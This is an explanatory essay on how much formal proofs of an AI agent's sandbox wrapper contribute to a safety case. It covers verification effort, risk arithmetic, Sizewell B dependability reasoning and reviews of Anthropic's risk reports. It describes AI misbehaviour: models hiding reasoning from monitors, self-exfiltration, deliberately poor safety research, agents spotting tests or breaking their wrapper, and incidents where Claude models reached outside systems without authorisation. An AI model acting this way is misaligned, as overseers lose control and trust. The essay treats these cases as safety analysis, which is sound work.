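Other programs can detect many of these changes. Kan and colleagues' software rejected any attempt that added an axiom or altered a lemma, and Rocq, the proof tool used for xv6, can list every axiom a theorem depends on. The finished xv6 theorem uses three axioms for legitimate reasons, so someone still has to judge whether each axiom is acceptable.

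### How much people still have to read

The xv6 development has about 1.6 million lines, most of them proofs that nobody needs to read. To understand the theorem about screen output, a reviewer has to read 4,627 lines of definitions and a standard processor model of about 21,000 lines. The definitions alone are about 70% as long as the kernel's own code. Nearly two thirds of them describe memory and devices, so they are assumptions about the machine.

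Kaashoek and Zeldovich checked these assumptions with 77 short test programs. They compared their model with an emulator and, for some tests, with a real circuit board and a simulated processor. This revealed 35 discrepancies. For example, the model's disk carried out requests in order, but the emulator's disk could reorder them. They corrected the model and then had to revise the proofs that relied on it.

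AI can also draft specifications. The system in *SpecAgent* (2026) writes them for about 62 cents per program. Specifying and verifying a parser for the certificates that identify websites took five calendar months by hand, though that parser may have been much harder than the average program in the *SpecAgent* test. A specification that follows the code can repeat the code's mistakes, as at Airbus.

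People therefore still review what the AI has stated. *KVerus* (2026) describes a system whose proofs go to human reviewers even after the verifier accepts them. The reviewers judge whether the specification is appropriate and whether other engineers could maintain the proof. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 formalized two written proofs in Isabelle. Each formalization ran to about 2,000 lines and cost roughly $140. The human reviewers mainly checked whether the formal statements and definitions matched the originals.

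### Renewing a guarantee at each release

The xv6 theorem applies to one exact binary. Any change to the source code can move functions to new addresses in memory, which breaks proofs throughout the kernel. Human engineers would be unlikely to repair them all after every change, but the agents did so 26 times. Of the 25 updates Kaashoek and Zeldovich could measure, the median took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The slowest took 12.2 hours, partly because the new code added a check that required a change to the specification. Together, the 25 updates used less than 2% of the agents' time on the project.

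If re-proving takes hours, a company can renew its guarantee at each release instead of freezing the software or letting the guarantee lapse. The company with the complaints agent could re-prove its wrapper before installing a new version. A program could then compare the theorem, definitions and axioms with those that a reviewer last approved. If they are identical, the earlier review still applies; otherwise, someone has to read the changes.

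Suppose the company releases a new wrapper every week, and reviewing a changed specification takes two days. If one release in ten changes the specification, reviews take about ten days a year. If every release does, they take 104 days, or nearly half of one reviewer's working year. Faster proving could add to this work, because a team that can redo its proofs overnight has less reason to keep the specification stable.

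Re-proving the wrapper does not renew the assumptions about the operating system and the agent's permissions, which the company still has to check separately.

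## How much a partial proof should count in a safety case

The company with the complaints agent can keep its proof about the wrapper up to date with little effort, but it still has to decide how much the proof reduces the risk to customers. That depends on how much of the risk came from the events the proof rules out and how likely the proof's assumptions are to hold.

### Coverage

Suppose the company's engineers list the ways in which the agent could cause harm and estimate how much each contributes to the total risk:

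| Route to harm | Share of estimated risk |
|---|---|
| The agent reads or changes files outside its folder | 30% |
| The agent drafts wrong or harmful advice, and staff send it | 40% |
| The agent fails to flag an urgent complaint | 20% |
| Someone steals complaints from the model's supplier | 10% |

The proof addresses only the first route. Suppose its assumptions, such as effect exclusivity, fail with a probability of 5%. The remaining risk, as a share of the former risk, is then at most:

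```
0.70 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.715
```

The proof covers routes that carry 30% of the risk and, with 5% doubt about its assumptions, removes 28.5% of the total. Eliminating that doubt would gain only another 1.5 percentage points, because the other 70% of the risk lies on routes the proof doesn't cover. Extending the proof to routes that carry half the risk, with the same 5% doubt, would reduce the remaining risk from 71.5% to 52.5%. An ordinary filter with no formal proof would leave 52% if it stopped 60% of the harm on routes that carry 80% of the risk.

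The calculation assumes that when an assumption fails, harm on the first route is no more likely than it was before the proof. This can be false if the company trusts the proof so much that it stops reading the file logs or stores more sensitive data on the same computer. If this makes harm on that route four times as likely whenever an assumption fails, the total rises from 71.5% to 76%.

The blocked harm must also not move to another route. An attacker who cannot make the agent open payroll files may try to make it draft a fraudulent letter instead. If half of the blocked risk moves this way, 86% of the original risk remains.

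The 5% has to be the probability that an assumption fails when harm would otherwise have occurred, not the average over all working days. An agent that tries to steal payroll files may also be unusually good at breaking into operating systems, so the assumptions may be less likely to hold against it than against a typical agent.

Nobody can measure the shares in the table precisely. Lee and colleagues point out that people who evaluate AI systems often have no stable ground truth, so they compare the system with an existing one. If the first route really carried 10% of the risk, the proof would leave 90.5% of it. Engineers should therefore repeat the calculation with the lowest and highest shares they consider plausible.

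### From confidence to a failure probability

Experts often express doubt in words such as "reasonably confident", which an assessor has to turn into a number before using it in a calculation. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes how the assessors of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor faced this problem in the early 1990s. The reactor's protection software was supposed to fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it had to act, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. However, the plant also had a simpler hardware protection system, and a review of the whole safety case showed that one failure in 1,000 would be good enough for the software.

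At one stage the reasoning seems to have been roughly that people were reasonably confident in one in 10,000, so they could treat one in 1,000 as certain. Bishop and colleagues worked out when such a step is justified. Let *y* be the claimed failure probability and *x* the assessor's doubt, meaning the probability that the true figure is worse than *y*. The assessor has not stated how much worse it might be. The most pessimistic possibility is that the system fails with probability exactly *y* if the claim is right, and on every demand if it is wrong. The probability of failure on the next demand is therefore at most:

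```
(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy
```

If an assessor is 99% confident that a system fails at most once in 10,000 demands, *x* is 0.01 and *y* is 0.0001. The bound is then 0.010099, or about one in 100, which is a hundred times worse than the claim. Strengthening the claim to one in a billion at the same confidence hardly helps, because the bound is still about one in 100. To support a bound of one in 1,000, the assessor would need 99.91% confidence in the original claim.

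For a formal proof, *y* is zero, because the theorem allows no failures of the kind it covers. The bound is then *x*, the probability that something in the trusted base is wrong. If *x* is 5%, the assessor can claim only that the probability of failure is at most one in 20 until they have other evidence.

Successful operation helps quickly. The table gives results from Bishop and colleagues for an assessor who starts out 99% confident that a system fails on at most 500 demands in a million. The columns differ in how much of this confidence comes from a belief that the software has no faults at all. The entries are failures per million demands:

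| Successful demands so far | No belief in fault-freeness | 50% probability of fault-freeness | 90% probability of fault-freeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,495 | 10,245 | 10,045 |
| 50 | 573 | 318 | 118 |
| 1,000 | 504 | 189 | 32 |

A single success rules out a system that fails every time, and 50 successes make any very high failure rate unlikely. But the figure in the first column can't fall below 500, however many successes there are, because the assessor has expressed no belief in a lower failure rate. This limit disappears if the assessor believes the software may be fault-free.

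These results require test demands that resemble real use and a way to recognise every failure. A program can recognise the wrapper's failures by checking whether a file lies inside a folder, but the company often can't recognise every failure in the agent's replies, because a customer may follow harmful advice without reporting it.

### Probability of perfection

The probability of perfection is an assessor's probability that a component has no faults of the kind in question. This differs from claiming a low failure rate. An engineer might believe that a small, proven program has no such faults, or that a large program certainly contains some but rarely fails. Bishop and colleagues think experts would be more comfortable judging that a small, proven program is free of these faults than estimating an extremely low failure rate.

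The difference matters most over long periods. Suppose a component will face a million demands in its lifetime. If it fails on one in 10,000, it will fail about 100 times, and the chance that it never fails is practically zero. If it has a 90% probability of perfection, the chance that it never fails is at least 90%, whether it faces a million demands or a billion.

Testing alone rarely supports such a claim. A system that passes 4,602 representative tests without a failure has, with 99% confidence, a failure probability below one in 1,000. But software that fails once in 10,000 demands would pass the same tests 63% of the time, and then almost certainly fail within the next million demands. Detecting such software by testing alone would take far more tests. For the same reason, New York's collision target of less than one in a billion hours is even harder to verify by testing.

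Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions*, combine a probability of perfection with a record of successful operation. Suppose the assessor starts with 90%, the component handles a million demands without failing, and another million lie ahead. If the component has a fault, let *a* be the chance that the fault stays hidden for a million demands. The chance of getting through the second million is then:

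```
(0.9 + 0.1 × a²) / (0.9 + 0.1 × a)
```

The assessor doesn't know *a*, but the result is never lower than about 97%. It is lowest when *a* is close to one half, because a worse fault would probably have appeared already and a milder one would probably stay hidden for the second million too. If the assessor starts with no belief in perfection, the formula reduces to *a*, which can be close to zero, so it gives no useful guarantee.

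An average failure probability can't replace this calculation. Suppose one program has a 10% chance of being completely broken and otherwise never fails, while another has an independent 10% chance of failing on each demand. Both have a 10% chance of failing on the next demand. The chance of completing 100 demands without a failure is 90% for the first program and 0.003% for the second.

### A complex component with a simple guard

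At Sizewell B, either the protection software or the simpler hardware protection could shut the reactor down. An AI agent and its wrapper form a similar pair for some kinds of harm. For example, a forbidden file access happens only if the agent proposes it and the wrapper lets it through. Suppose the agent goes wrong on one demand in 1,000 and the wrapper on one in 100. Multiplying these rates to get one in 100,000 is valid only if the failures are independent. However, the same demands may be difficult for both, and in the worst case the wrapper fails every time the agent does, so the pair fails on one demand in 1,000.

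Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found a multiplication that is valid, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*. Let *p* be the probability that the complex component fails on a random demand, and *q* the probability that the simple one is imperfect. Then:

```
P(both fail on a random demand) ≤ p × q
```

The argument has three steps:

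1. A perfect component never fails, so both can fail only if the simple one is imperfect.
2. In the worst case, an imperfect simple component fails whenever the complex one does.
3. The simple component either has a fault or doesn't, from the day its engineers finish it. A failure of the complex component on a particular demand cannot change this, so the two probabilities can be multiplied.

With *p* at one in 1,000 and *q* at one in 100, the bound is one in 100,000. This holds only if the simple component can prevent the harm by itself. A wrapper can do this for forbidden file operations but not for bad advice. The two components must not depend on the same faulty part, such as a shared sensor, and the assessor's doubts about *p* and *q* must be independent. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the engineers misunderstood a requirement in a way that makes both components fail, the bound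 rises to about one in 1,000. Such a mistake is more plausible if the AI model that runs the agent also wrote the wrapper's specification.

The condition that demands are random may not hold for an AI agent, because the agent partly selects its own inputs. It decides which files to request, and each result affects what it requests next. Testers might find that an agent proposes a forbidden action in one run out of 1,000. If the agent can tell tests from real use, or if an attacker can steer it, the rate in real use may be much higher. An assessor who has no reliable value for *p* can set it to 1. The bound then becomes *q*, so the claim depends entirely on the wrapper.

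This weaker bound already accounts for an agent that searches for the wrapper's faults, because the second step assumes that every fault matters. It doesn't account for an agent that creates new faults. If the agent breaks into the operating system and changes the wrapper's memory, a wrapper that was perfect can become faulty. The value of *q* must therefore include the probability that the agent can make one of the proof's assumptions false.

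### Where proven systems have failed

Assessors need evidence for values such as *x* and *q*, and there isn't much. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three research systems that coordinate work across several computers. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in the code that connected the proven parts to the operating system and network, three in specifications and two in verification tools. None of the 16 was in the proven protocols.

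In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random C programs and compared how different compilers translated them. They reported more than 325 bugs in three years. Every compiler they tested produced wrong code at least once, including CompCert, which Airbus later adopted. CompCert's wrong code came from a part its developers had not proven correct. The compiler's model of one processor was also incomplete, because it allowed numbers too large for a 16-bit field in an instruction. Yang and colleagues later tested a newer version for about six years of processor time and found no more wrong code.

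seL4's developers report the same pattern. All this supports a high probability of perfection for the proven part alone and a lower one for the system people install, which includes its interfaces and specifications. Neither study gives a failure rate, since a bug count doesn't show how often a bug causes harm. Even so, an assessor would need strong reasons to give a newly proven system a 99% probability of perfection as installed, when Fonseca and colleagues found faults around the proofs of research systems whose developers were experts.

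### Looking for reasons to be wrong

Assurance 2.0, an approach devised by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, starts with a search for defeaters, which are reasons why the argument might be wrong. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), they ask for arguments so well supported that no credible new information would change the conclusion. Assessors consider numbers only after they judge the argument to be sound. For the complaints agent, a search for defeaters might give this list:

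| Reason the argument could be wrong | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent has another route to the internet | List and test every connection, and close any that works |
| The path rule also admits the folder `/complaints-archive` | Correct the specification and repeat the proof |
| The file library follows shortcuts out of the folder | Switch this feature off and test the result |
| A future model could break into the operating system | Accept the doubt until the next attack test, and let the claim expire then |

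The first three entries lead to changes that make the system safer, which changing the estimated doubt from 5% to 3% would not have done. The last entry remains an acknowledged risk, which the assessor can now try to quantify.

There are still good reasons to express confidence in numbers. Bishop and colleagues note that nobody at Sizewell B made clear how confident the assessors were in the figure of one in 1,000, how confident they needed to be, or what they did with the remaining doubt. Without numbers, "high confidence" can mean a doubt of 5% to one person and 0.1% to another. The company also couldn't compare its proof with the filter that left 52% of the risk.

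The case against using numbers is that people are bad at estimating very small probabilities, as Bishop and colleagues acknowledge. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of safety assessments that were badly wrong. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) adds that expensive analyses behind claims of extremely rare accidents are often wrong, and not necessarily because of bad faith. Numbers can also hide an omission, because the shares in the coverage table add up to 100% even if nobody has thought of a fifth route to harm.

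Risk estimates are more reliable for comparing two safety measures than for showing that the total risk is below a fixed limit. If the engineers' estimate of the total risk is wrong by a factor of ten, the proof still removes 28.5% of that risk. But their estimate of the remaining risk is wrong by the same factor, so they could not safely use it to show that the risk is within a legal limit. In either case, the engineers have to search for defeaters first, because a calculation can't account for a doubt that nobody has found.

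### Anthropic's risk reports

AI companies have begun to publish long safety arguments, though mostly with verbal ratings instead of numbers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) considered whether the company's models might act on harmful aims of their own and contribute to a catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. The argument covered nine pathways, including a model copying itself out of the company, deliberately doing poor safety research, and sabotaging decisions in a major government.

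METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the sabotage risk was low. But METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) objected to the claim that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought simple reasoning about a harmful aim might not appear in the model's written reasoning at all, so Anthropic's tests could miss it. It also asked Anthropic to make clear which evidence was critical, meaning that a different result would change the conclusion, which is close to what Bloomfield and Rushby recommend.

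A proof of isolation would have helped most with the pathway in which a model copies itself out, because engineers can define the permitted connections exactly. It could also have supported the argument about unauthorised copies running inside the company. It would have done little about poor research, since a model needs no extra permissions to do research badly, and nothing about hidden reasoning.

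Anthropic's later argument is larger. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the report runs to 186 pages and that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment, meaning harmful aims or behaviour that developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds this part of the case on eight claims. A proof could contribute to some of them:

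| Claim in Anthropic's argument | What a proof could contribute |
|---|---|
| Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Nothing with current methods |
| Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Limits on what a misbehaving model can reach |
| Unknown severe misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely | Nothing with current methods |
| Expected harm from unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low | The same limits, for any context in which the assumptions hold |
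| Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from the known and context-dependent kinds | Evidence that sandboxes isolate models and that actions can't bypass the monitors |
| Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | The same evidence, if the model cannot break the assumptions |
| The analysis of threats is sufficient | Nothing, because a proof can't find a threat that nobody listed |
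| The risk that someone deliberately engineers misalignment is low | Evidence about who can change the weights, but not about every way to influence training |

In METR's October review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk from the models in use in July was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good. They did not think the report came close to ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. Examples in the unpublished version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or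 redacted the review but made no redactions.

A proof could not have removed the doubt about misalignment, because nobody can yet define misalignment formally, let alone prove that a model that size is free of it. A proof also could not have shown that Anthropic's tests would detect a dangerous model. For monitoring, engineers could try to prove that every action reaches the monitor before it takes effect. They would still have to test whether the monitor detects sabotage, because it relies on a trained model to do so.

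The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, which the blog post mentions in the part of the report on chemical and biological weapons, illustrates the same division. If some requests never reached a classifier, a proof about the software that routes requests could have revealed the gap. If the classifier received the requests but misjudged them, the gap would have remained even though the proof succeeded.

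A proof could have helped more with METR's main reason for agreeing, which was that the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. That argument gets weaker with every better model. An isolation theorem doesn't weaken in the same way, although a very capable model might still break its assumptions. If Anthropic had proven that its internal models were isolated, METR could have relied less on the models' limited capabilities and more on a safeguard whose assumptions it could list and test.

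Formal proof can contribute less to Anthropic's argument about automated research, because a theorem about a model's permissions would not show whether the model speeds up research, which has to be measured. METR (2026) judged in May that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

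### When isolation failed in practice

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents that a proof might have prevented. Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the open internet.

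A proof could have helped here if it had covered the configuration the testers installed, as seL4's proof about access rights does. A proof about a hypervisor alone would not have been enough, because the hypervisor would still allow a connection that someone had permitted by mistake.

Anthropic had to look for harm afterwards, and its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of runs that also had internet access. A wider search covered 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and the search found no other case of similar severity. Such a search depends on collecting the right transcripts and recognising the harm in them. A proof that the test machines had no outside connection would also have covered runs missing from the collection, if its assumptions held.

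The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so an isolation proof would have treated the connection as permitted. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two problems with the models' behaviour, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Better isolation could have contained some of that behaviour but would not have corrected it.

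### When a proof draws attention from larger risks

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) warn in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that a badly made safety case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision without examining it. They also criticise an AI safety case for attaching evidence to a claim without an argument to connect the two. This mistake is tempting with a proof, because a hurried reader who sees "the wrapper is formally verified" next to "the agent is safe" may assume that the first supports the second, even if nobody has justified the connection.

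The same criticism contains a reason to value proofs. Feakins and colleagues object that many AI safety cases treat a model as safe because its developers found no problems before release. In aerospace, engineers justify safety largely through decisions they made throughout development, and testing is only one part of the argument. A company makes this kind of decision when it designs a small wrapper, limits its permissions and proves that it enforces them.

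A proof can nevertheless increase the total risk if it draws attention away from other sources of risk. In the coverage example, the proof removed 28.5% of the risk and left unchanged the 70% that came from the other three routes. If managers then move staff away from checking draft replies and urgent complaints, and the risk on those three routes grows by more than 41%, the total risk will be higher than before the proof. The proof tool would not detect this increase, because every theorem would still hold.

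The temptation to focus too much on a proof is greater in AI because few other claims are precise. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for outsiders to verify or disprove. Rather than check the claims companies make now, Cotra would have investigators produce much more concrete evidence about the risk and publish as much of it as possible. A theorem about a wrapper is easier to check than companies' current claims, but that is a poor reason to devote most of an assessment to it.

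A simple precaution is to record, next to the theorem, the estimated share of the risk that the proof covers and the largest risk it leaves out. For the complaints agent, the entry could read: "This proof addresses about 30% of the estimated risk. The largest remaining risk is wrong or harmful advice, which the company controls only through testing and staff review."
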